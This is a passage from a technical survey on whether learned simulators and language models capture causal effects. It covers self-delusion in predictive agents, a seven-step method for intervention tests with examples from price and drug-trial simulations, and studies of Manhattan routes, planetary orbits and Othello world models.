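Those repeated rounds are a simple form of training by interaction, in which a model acts, receives the real results and learns from them. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether such training removes the delusion. They trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game. The correct settings for the other five changed each game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned that the lock opened once an expert had set the last switches, and it predicted that the lock would also open after its own guesses.

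The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. The divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true chance fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the last five settings. A model trained only on random play found the code 0.05% of the time. The model had therefore learned most of its skill from the expert recordings, and training on its own games mainly corrected its predictions.

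Douglas and colleagues also describe an error about the model's own future actions. In a three-round card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them pick a heart later. A model trained on these games and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only one time in three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win. Its first move is too cautious because it reflects the random players' later mistakes.

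Retraining the model on the games it wins also corrects this. The share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this type, the process converges to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action some chance.

These gains depend on recording how the attempts turned out. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text is simply added to the web pages used to retrain it, the training will confirm its delusions. Luck also still adds noise to interactive training. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) splits the variation in a language-model agent's rewards into a part explained by the environment's random events and a remainder. Comparing two attempts under the same random events cancels the environment's part. If that part makes up three quarters of the variation, comparisons under separate events need four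 times as many attempts to be equally precise.

### Language-model agents and their own earlier words

In text, the hidden factor is what the writer knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and happens to sample the name "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually checked, so in human writing the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. A model that treats its own guess as equally good evidence will then write as if Maxwell were the author.

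Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran an experiment close to this example. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then gave a final answer, sometimes after advice. The second prompt either showed or hid the first answer. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the first answer should have made no difference, since the model had produced it from the same question. Without any advice, the model's confidence was about 21 percentage points too high on average when the first answer was visible, and almost exactly right when it was hidden.

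When the researchers replaced the model's answer on an easy task with a wrong one, the model corrected it 74.5% of the time, so copying alone does not explain the model's tendency to keep a visible answer. The results fit a model that treats its own answer as evidence, though a learned preference for consistency could produce similar results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer. o1-preview had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so such training does not automatically remove the tendency.

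Other experiments suggest that it can help. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models slot-machine problems with randomly generated histories, in which the frequency of a choice was unrelated to its quality. When one choice appeared many times, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 picked it 96% of the time, much like the deluded runs in the five-arm example. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, but it settled too early on the best option it had tried. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards made them explore more, though still too little.

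*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models kept a running sum over many turns while the researchers planted errors in the earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models may have been imitating an unreliable writer. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have led them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. However, these models also worked without their earlier reasoning in view, and removing the history helped ordinary models too, so the experiment does not show whether the accuracy came from the training or from having less of the history in view.

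*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, over 196 steps, using tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The system repeated the arithmetic and compared the answers to keep errors out, so the run provides little evidence about how a model behaves once its history contains errors.

To apply the remedy of Ortega and colleagues, a model must at least tell its own words from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs of this ability in models trained further after learning to predict text. These models were more certain about the next word when reading their own responses than when reading another model's responses to the same questions. Llama 3.1 without further training showed no such difference. In OLMo 3, an openly documented model, the difference first appeared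 after training on example responses and widened with reinforcement learning.

A model that recognizes its own words may still treat them as evidence about the world. It could be more certain about the next word because it can predict its own habits, or because it treats its earlier guesses as true. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and models much less capable than the best of 2026. They did not test agents, whose histories mix their own words with tool results and retrieved documents.

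## How to build an intervention test

An intervention test can measure whether a particular model makes the mistakes described so far. It changes one input or one part of the world, holds the rest fixed, and compares the model's predicted change with the true one. Building such a test takes seven steps. The third, changing only one thing, is the hardest with generative models.

### 1. Name the action, the outcome and the comparison

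An intervention test needs a specific question, such as how many more of the clinic's patients would recover if all of them got the drug than if none did. "Does the model know what the drug does?" is too vague to test. The difference in recoveries is a causal effect, which *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) writes as the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it.

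The comparison is easy to get wrong. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, built a test from drug trial results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Each item is the outcome in a treatment group minus the outcome in a comparison group. The first version paired the groups by their text descriptions. In an audit of 100 items, every number was right but only 76 pairings were valid. Some items compared two doses of the same drug, and others compared groups from different stages of a trial. After repairs, 96 of 100 pairings in a fresh audit were valid, and one language model's apparent benefit from knowing the drug had shrunk by almost a third. The final test has 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 trials.

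### 2. Choose an intervention on which rival models disagree

A test is useful only if a causal model and a correlational model would predict different results. Passive records cannot distinguish the coin-toss model of the invented clinic from the hidden-severity model, but a randomized trial of the drug would, because one model predicts harm and the other predicts a benefit. A good test of the driving simulator is to pull over at randomly chosen moments. The simulator will predict an ambulance, but usually none will come. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) uses 50 artificial test worlds selected for such disagreement. In each, two variables are negatively correlated even though raising one raises the other.

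If several causal models fit the existing data, a tester can choose among possible experiments systematically. Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, proposes picking the intervention q with the highest value of

A(q) = max d_q(M, M′) − λ · c(q).

Here d_q(M, M′) is the distance between the outcomes that two candidate models M and M′ predict under q, and the maximum runs over all pairs of remaining candidates. The cost of the experiment is c(q), and λ is the weight given to that cost. The tester runs the chosen experiment, discards the candidates that predicted it badly, and repeats.

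The smallest example has two variables, X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.6. Either X causes Y or Y causes X, and passive data look the same in both cases. If the tester sets X to a, the average of Y moves to 0.6a if X causes Y and stays at 0 if Y causes X. A larger a separates the two predictions further but may cost more. If the cost is a² and its weight λ is 0.2, the separation minus the weighted cost, 0.6a − 0.2a², is largest at a = 1.5.

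Eslami also simulated a chain of four variables in which the directions of the three links were unknown, giving eight candidates. Setting the second variable shows in one experiment whether the first, third and fourth respond. The disagreement rule found the right candidate after 1.50 experiments on average, compared with 2.24 for random choice. The simulation had no noise. Passive data could also have excluded some candidates beforehand, because in half of them two arrows meet at one variable, which leaves a trace in the correlations. The rule also depends on the true model being among the candidates. Because repeated selection can overfit to the chosen experiments, Eslami recommends holding back some interventions for a final test.

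### 3. Change one thing and hold the rest fixed

In an exact simulator, the tester restores a saved state, changes the action and reruns the simulation with the same random numbers. A learned simulator with an action input allows nearly the same procedure. In small models, researchers can also change internal activity directly. With a language model, the prompt is often the only thing a tester can change. Editing a prompt differs from intervening because the model treats the new words as evidence and may infer that other things have changed too.

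Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem with simulated customers. They took one top-selling supermarket product from each of 40 categories and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played a customer who saw one product at one price and decided whether to buy it. Gui and Toubia ran each combination of product and price 50 times. They also surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States, who answered the same kind of question for all 40 products at randomly drawn prices.

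Real people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at middling prices, and this held when the price of zero was excluded. To see what else the price had changed, the researchers had the model fill in facts that the prompt left open. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These may well go together in shop records, but in an experiment, today's randomly drawn price cannot change what the customer paid last time.

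Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $8" could introduce a question about customers who happened to find the product at that price, P(Y | X = 8), or about customers for whom someone set the price at $8, P(Y | do(X = 8)). As with the two clinics that shared one table, no model, however capable, can get both answers right from the same prompt.

#### Adding details or disclosing the experiment

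Stating the other facts in the prompt, so that the model cannot infer them from the price, worked only partly. When the researchers fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Mentioning the rival's price had made it decisive, though real shoppers often don't notice it. In another test, the researchers described each simulated customer with facts about a real survey participant. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but adding ten more traits raised it to about 20.

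Gui and Toubia therefore propose "unblinding", or disclosing the experiment to the model. They tell the model in a new prompt that a survey draws the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the draw. The new prompt reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But it also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so part of the gain may come from the role.

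The remaining error could also be large. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 53 points to 40. Further training on the survey answers helped much more, cutting the error on unfamiliar product groups to 13 points with the old prompt and 11 with the new one. Disclosure mattered most when the researchers added Amazon shopping records, which contain purchases but no decisions against buying. The error was then 23 points with the old prompt in both training and testing, and 12 with the new one in both.

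#### Later replies

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the original prompt, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and adding only an introduction that described the price experiment. All five models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, failed to reproduce the human pattern without the introduction and succeeded with it. Better reasoning alone had therefore not solved the problem. GPT-4o's written reasoning had treated a price of zero as a likely mistake, but with the introduction it treated the product as free. The standard of success was modest, however, since a model can produce a falling demand curve without correctly estimating how steeply demand falls.

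Disclosure may also change the behavior that researchers want to simulate, since a shopper in a real store is not thinking about a pricing experiment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that disclosure could restore a plausible demand curve while altering the psychological process behind the simulated choice.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe the same problem in conversations. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete; with the other coach, it may play someone less active. The two conversations then compare two different men as well as two coaches. If L is the stated description, X the unstated traits and A the coach, the simulated average is

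E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ_x E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | A = a, L).

A randomized experiment would use the weights P(X = x | L), which are the same for both coaches. The clinic's records were misleading in the same way.

To check for this form of the problem, the tester asks the simulated user after the conversation about something the coach could not have changed, such as race or a long-held belief. If the answers differ between the two coaches, the simulated population has drifted. Lin and colleagues measure the drift by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answer probabilities. If 70% of users report having played sports at school after one coach and 40% after the other, the distance is 0.3. Small samples exaggerate the distance. With 20 runs per coach and a trait that half the users have, chance alone produces a distance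 of about 0.13 on average. A poorly chosen question can also miss drift in the traits that matter.

Lin and colleagues found drift in several families of models. To reduce it, they asked simulated users in both conditions about a relevant trait, picked one answer at random, and added it to the description for both conditions. Traits closely related to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias substantially, while others helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. Gui and Toubia similarly found that one trait about spending helped greatly and a long list of other traits did harm. A few relevant details, together with a check for drift, are therefore safer than a long description.

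### 4. Obtain the true answer

The correct answers used for scoring must also come from an intervention. Scoring the clinic's model against the clinic's records would reward it for repeating the confounded recovery rates in them.

A real experiment is the most direct source of answers for an intervention test, but its results are noisy. In Koyun's test of trials with yes-or-no outcomes, chance accounts for about 9% of the variance in the measured effects, which even a perfect model could not predict. Published results may also have been in a language model's training data. To check this, Koyun tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished and reported results after its training data ended. Including the drug's identity gave no measurable benefit on these comparisons, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether memorized results had helped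 on older trials.

An exact simulator, such as a game engine, can run both actions from the same state as often as the tester likes. Its results are correct for the simulated world, which may differ from the real one. Sometimes a known rule is enough, such as that a heavier weight stretches the same spring further. A rule this imprecise gives only the direction of the change.

### 5. Decide whether the intervention lies inside the support

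If the training data include the action in the situation under test, the test shows whether the model has separated the action's effect from people's reasons for choosing it. If they do not, the test shows whether the model can extend what it learned to a new case. The tester should report the two kinds of test separately, because a failure on the second may be due only to missing data.

In the price experiment, a wrong prediction at a price of zero could come from a lack of examples, because supermarkets rarely give products away. But the curve had the wrong shape even when that price was excluded, which is stronger evidence of a problem with how the model handled prices. Koyun made a similar check on a model trained on earlier trials. Including the drug's name did not improve the model's predictions for the 592 comparisons whose drugs were absent from the training data, or even for the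 286 whose drugs were present.

The intervention chosen in step 2 can fall outside the support without the tester noticing. Eslami points out that a very extreme intervention can make a model's predictions fail for reasons unrelated to the direction of cause and effect. Testers can reduce this risk by setting the range of allowed interventions before searching for the most revealing one.

### 6. Score the predicted change

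Realistic or accurate outputs do not guarantee an accurate difference between them. In the clinic, 60% of patients recover if no one gets the drug and 70% if everyone does. Four invented simulators might predict the following:

| Simulator | Without the drug | With the drug | Predicted change | Average error in the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 65% | 65% | 0 | 5 points |
| Wrong direction | 67% | 63% | −4 points | 7 points |
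| Wrong size | 60% | 90% | +30 points | 10 points |
| Correct change | 45% | 55% | +10 points | 15 points |

Ranking the simulators by the error in each rate puts the one that ignores the drug first and the one with the correct effect last. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a related result, in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. This can happen when the errors are related to the variable under study. Video generators should likewise be scored on the difference between paired clips.

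A test should also count the three kinds of failure separately, because an average error cannot distinguish a simulator that ignores the action from one that responds in the wrong direction. The first gives a planner no reason to prefer either action, while the second leads the planner to choose the worse one.

#### How many runs a comparison needs

Even a perfect simulator can appear to get the direction wrong if the tester runs it too few times. Suppose it has the clinic's true recovery rates, 60% and 70%, and the tester simulates 20 patients in each group, or arm. The observed difference then varies around 10 points with a standard deviation of

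√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.15,

or 15 points. By the usual normal approximation, the difference has the wrong sign about 25% of the time. With 200 patients per arm, the standard deviation falls to 4.7 points and the wrong sign appears about 2% of the time. An effect half as large would need roughly four times as many runs for the same reliability.

Measuring the size of an effect takes more runs than finding its direction. With 200 runs per arm, the 95% margin of error is still about 9 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 3 takes about 1,900 runs per arm. If the true answer comes from a real experiment, it also has a margin of error, so 20 trials of each action on a physical robot leave the true effect uncertain.

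Using the same random events in both arms can help a lot. If the drug rescues one patient in ten and harms nobody, 20 matched pairs will never make it look harmful, though they will show no difference about 12% of the time. Exact matching may not be possible in a learned simulator, because changing the action can also change the patient, even with the same random seed.

### 7. Compare with simple baselines

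To interpret a score, the tester needs to know what a model could score without using the action. One baseline predicts no change, and another always predicts the average change in the training data. A more demanding baseline is a copy of the same model that never receives the action.

Koyun built such copies by hiding the drug's name and description while leaving in the disease, the outcome measure, the type of patient and the type of comparison. "Interventional skill" is then

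1 − (mean squared error with the drug shown) / (mean squared error with the drug hidden).

The table gives results for 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. The middle columns show how much each model reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average effect. The first model learned only from earlier trials in the registry, and the other three are language models that read each trial's plan.

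| Model | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained model | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

The column with the drug shown is not enough to establish that a model predicts treatment effects. All four models seem to do so in that column, but the registry-trained model did better with the drug hidden, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of its accuracy. For the two smaller language models, the margin of error reaches zero. Koyun interprets the negative score as no detectable skill, since it came mostly from how the model combined the drug text with the other text.

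The baseline hides the drug, but a trial's other details give clues about it. From those details, Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the drug's class correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Interventional skill therefore understates how much the models know about treatments. Anyone building a baseline like this should check how well the remaining inputs predict the hidden one.

Koyun also tested whether the models used the drug as a treatment. Swapping the treatment and comparison groups should reverse the predicted effect. The swap reversed the sign of Claude Sonnet 5's prediction in 86% of cases, excluding those where the original prediction was trivial, but reversed the sign of only 7% of the registry-trained model's predictions. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 87% larger when the drug was replaced with an unrelated one, such as an allergy pill in a heart trial, than when the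 drug was hidden.

### Pooling results from different settings

A test usually covers several environments, models and kinds of action. Combining the results into one number can reverse a finding, as combining mild and severe cases did in the clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, analyzed 1,240 learned simulators of three tasks, such as two agents passing each other in a narrow corridor. Most of the simulators used a causal graph that an algorithm had recovered from their training data. The researchers asked whether more accurate graphs went with better predictions when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. Across all the runs, larger errors in the graph went with smaller errors in prediction. But the tasks differed about tenfold in their number of variables and in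 the typical size of their errors, so the pooled correlation largely reflected differences between tasks. Within settings, larger graph errors went with larger prediction errors, with a correlation of up to +0.59.

That correlation still did not show that accurate graphs improve predictions. Simulators that never received a graph had a similar correlation, +0.69, between their prediction errors and the errors in the graph recovered from the same data. Both errors depended on the share of random actions in the training data, because more random actions made it easier to recover the graph and to learn how the environment worked. When Ghosh and colleagues held that share fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01. An intervention test avoids the first reversal if the tester calculates each predicted change within one setting before averaging, and also reports each setting separately. To find out whether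 a feature such as the graph helps, the tester has to add or remove it while keeping the training data the same.

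## Tests in small worlds whose causes are known

Changing only one thing and obtaining the true answer are hard parts of an intervention test, but they become easy when researchers build the world themselves. The researchers write its rules, generate the training data from those rules, and can compute the result of any action. Such worlds are far simpler than a hospital or a road, and most of the models trained on them are small. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can and cannot produce, but they provide less evidence about the largest models.

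### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next direction without giving them a map. One training set held 2.9 million shortest routes. A second held 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths. The third held 91 million random walks.

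On ordinary tests, all three models seemed to have learned the street map. Their top choice for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But a legal next step can be easy to produce. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

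The researchers therefore forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's proposed turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
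| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A detour is an intervention on the turn. There is no confounding, because the intersection and the turn alone determine where the taxi goes. The difficulty is support, meaning whether the training data cover such turns. Shortest routes never include a taxi leaving the best path and finding its way back, while random walks contain many odd turns. The models in the last two rows both had 1.5 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference between them, although the random-walk model also had about three times as many routes to learn from. The shortest-route model had 89 million parameters.

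Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. On a test of this, scored from 0 to 1, even the random-walk model got only 0.50, and the others got 0.10 or less. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. True routes with errors added at the model's error rate gave a much cleaner map. The researchers concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the streets of Manhattan.

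### Planets and the force that moves them

A later study examined a similar question about orbits. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Both accounts fit an undisturbed orbit, but only Newton's predicts a planet's new path after something knocks it off course.

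In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that already computed forces should learn this from a few examples, but after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

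They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula linking the predicted forces to the masses and the distance. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

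That comparison favored the second model. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a list of positions contains little information about that mass, which is required in the force formula. This makes the test harsher than it looks, though it doesn't obviously explain why distance should drop out of a formula. The study also tested how the network learned a new task, but not whether the predicted path would change correctly if a planet were pushed.

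Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighboring places, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits around a fixed sun, entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training inputs to make the network less sensitive to its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

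When a network was given two past positions, which are enough to determine a planet's place and velocity, a linear formula could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When a network was given 100 positions, the force could be read less accurately (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly (0.998). The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so an engineer choosing between the two by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

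### Records that point the wrong way

Xining Xun's 2026 experiment, *Evidence-Type Competition*, includes a hidden cause in every test world, unlike the street and orbit worlds, which had none. Each world has 5 to 12 variables. A hidden factor Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y. Z has the stronger influence, so a high X goes with a low Y in passive records. In one of the 50 worlds, the correlation between X and Y is −0.86, yet raising X by one unit raises Y by about 0.53.

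Xun trained a network with 25.7 million parameters on a constant supply of new worlds. Its input was a handful of records from one world, followed by a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given number. Each record was either observational or came from an intervention on X. Xun asked about five values of X and fitted a line through the answers. A slope above 0.05 counted as the right direction, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat.

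Xun tested whether training on more interventions would keep a model from confusing correlation with effect. The share of interventional examples in training rose from none to all, while the records in the context stayed observational. The model did not predict the right direction in a larger share of worlds. Its predicted response to X more than doubled in size but still pointed the wrong way. The network had learned from the interventions that setting X moves Y, but it took the direction of the effect from the observational records in the context.

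Xun then trained three networks entirely on interventional questions. The networks differed only in the kind of records that came with each question, in both training and testing.

| Records in the context | Right direction | Flat | Reversed | Average slope, as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
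| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

Some of these reversals could come from noise in the records. Even a perfect line-fitter would get the direction wrong in 26% of worlds if it saw only four noisy interventional records. Xun cut this rate to 9% by averaging the answers over eight fresh sets of records. Noise alone would explain four reversals in 50 worlds, but 19 and 29 are far too many for it to explain.

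The first row does not show a failure of reasoning, because observations like these could equally have come from a world in which X lowers Y, just as two different clinics could produce the same table. Following the correlation was also sensible, because it gives the right direction for most pairs of variables in the training worlds.

The middle row is more revealing, because the network had interventional records that contradicted the correlation. Its context held four observations and two interventions. Doubling the interventions did not change the result. When the observations were removed, in a small check on nine worlds, the same network got the direction right in seven, and its average slope rose to 56% of the true one. The network had therefore learned to use interventions, but the observations in its context kept it from using them.

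The effect grew gradually as observations were added back one at a time. With four interventional records and one observation, the network got 31 of 37 worlds right and reversed one. With four observations, it got 17 right and reversed 11. The numbers in the records mattered more than the extra lines of text. In a separate comparison of 33 worlds, the network reversed nine with the real observations and only one when Xun replaced every number in them with zero.

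#### How far the 41 correct answers go

In all 50 worlds the true effect was positive, so a program that always answered "Y rises" would have scored 50. Xun checked for this with small textbook worlds from CLadder, a set of causal questions for language models. In 27 of these worlds raising X lowers Y, and the network that had only interventional records reversed the direction in 24.

Xun therefore retrained the network on worlds where the effect was randomly positive or negative. On new worlds of this kind, its average slope was 74% of the true slope, which was possible only if it inferred the direction from the records. But on the textbook worlds, its bias towards positive answers was as strong as before. A network retrained in the same way on mixed records hardly responded to X.

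Xun also trained larger versions with 0.93 billion parameters. With mixed records, the larger network reversed 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave readable answers. With interventions only, it reversed 3 of 50, but got just 14 right and gave a flat answer in the other 33. The larger networks had the same number of training steps as the smaller ones and a different learning rate, so this result does not show that size itself weakens the response.

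### Single links and chains

Xun's networks had to find one effect at a time, but a planner often needs to follow several in a row, since an action may matter only through its effect on something else. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, tests whether language models already trained on ordinary text can do this. The researchers generated worlds of true-or-false variables with known causal links, described examples from them in words, and trained the models further on those descriptions. They then asked the models to make simple predictions, draw conclusions from observations, and predict the results of interventions.

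The models learned individual mechanisms. They also handled a changed distribution of cases if the training data had included some examples from it. They did poorly at combining known mechanisms into new causal chains, handling worlds with a new structure, and applying what they had learned from one kind of question to another. For example, a model may correctly predict that a button sets off an alarm and that the alarm closes a door, but fail to predict that pressing the button closes the door. Such a model could pass many intervention tests on single links and still mislead a planner that needs the whole chain.

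### Changing the board inside an Othello model

The best-known evidence that next-step training can produce more than a list of correlations comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of many squares, and a list of past moves does not include those colors.

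Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million random legal games of Othello, written only as lists of squares. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of them still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so the network had not memorized the games.

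The researchers next trained a "probe", a separate small classifier that reads the color of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information about the board, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

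Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a network trained on Othello records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding one fixed pattern of activity is enough to change how the network records a square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven kinds of language model trained on Othello learned the board layout and that their learned features were very similar.

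The inner board explains only part of the network's behavior. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it probably has a shortcut for nearly full boards. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to output the board. Many of the boards were wrong but had exactly the same legal next moves as the true boards, so the networks may have kept only the information about the position that they needed for prediction.

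The training games mattered here as well. When Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to the Othello networks, the network trained on random games played almost perfectly despite forced detours. The network trained on championship games, which are better played but far fewer and less varied, failed immediately.

### The street map, seen from inside

The Othello methods later led to a different conclusion about the Manhattan model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network trained on random walks and found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for the current intersection while the network was processing a route, and adding the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next move was the one that leads from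 the new intersection to the destination. It never made that move without an edit, and made it in 8% of trials when they inserted the patterns of random intersections.

The network also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and entered a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets. The strange map of 2024 therefore arose mostly because the network, despite having a good map, sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. This happened mainly when a taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of one test. The signal for the true position then weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success under heavy detours rose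 from 63% to 72%.

The networks trained on shortest routes did not have such a map. Teleporting worked reliably for 94% of intersections in the random-walk network but for only 15% in the shortest-route network. The original conclusion thus holds for the models trained only on shortest routes.

Some of the remaining errors came from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) made six training passes over the random walks, because performance had usually not levelled off after the original study's single pass. It used a deep, narrow network with 88 million parameters. In the tests by Beckmann and colleagues, a network of this design completed 78% of heavily detoured rides, compared with 63% for the original 1.5-billion-parameter network.

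### Reading causes from attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for causal structure in another part of the network. In a GPT-type model, information passes between positions in a sequence only through attention, which gives each position a set of weights on itself and the positions before it. If A is the table of these weights and V holds the values being combined, the output is

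Z = AV.

A linear structural causal model has a similar form. If G lists the strength of each direct influence and U the chance inputs, then X = GX + U, and therefore

X = (I − G)⁻¹U,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the influence of one variable on another along every path. If one move affects a second with strength 0.5, and the second affects a third with strength 0.4, the path between them contributes 0.2. Rohekar and colleagues rescale A and treat it as this matrix. They then apply standard tests of independence to work out which moves in a game depended on which. In one Othello game, the resulting graph made the first move the only cause of the third, which was legal only because the first had turned a disc black.

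One study tested the idea on networks trained on real Othello and chess games, using random legal games that differed from the training data. The more clearly the tests separated dependent from independent moves, the more often the network's next move was legal. Switching off the parts of the attention layer with the clearest structure also did more damage than switching off those with the least clear structure.

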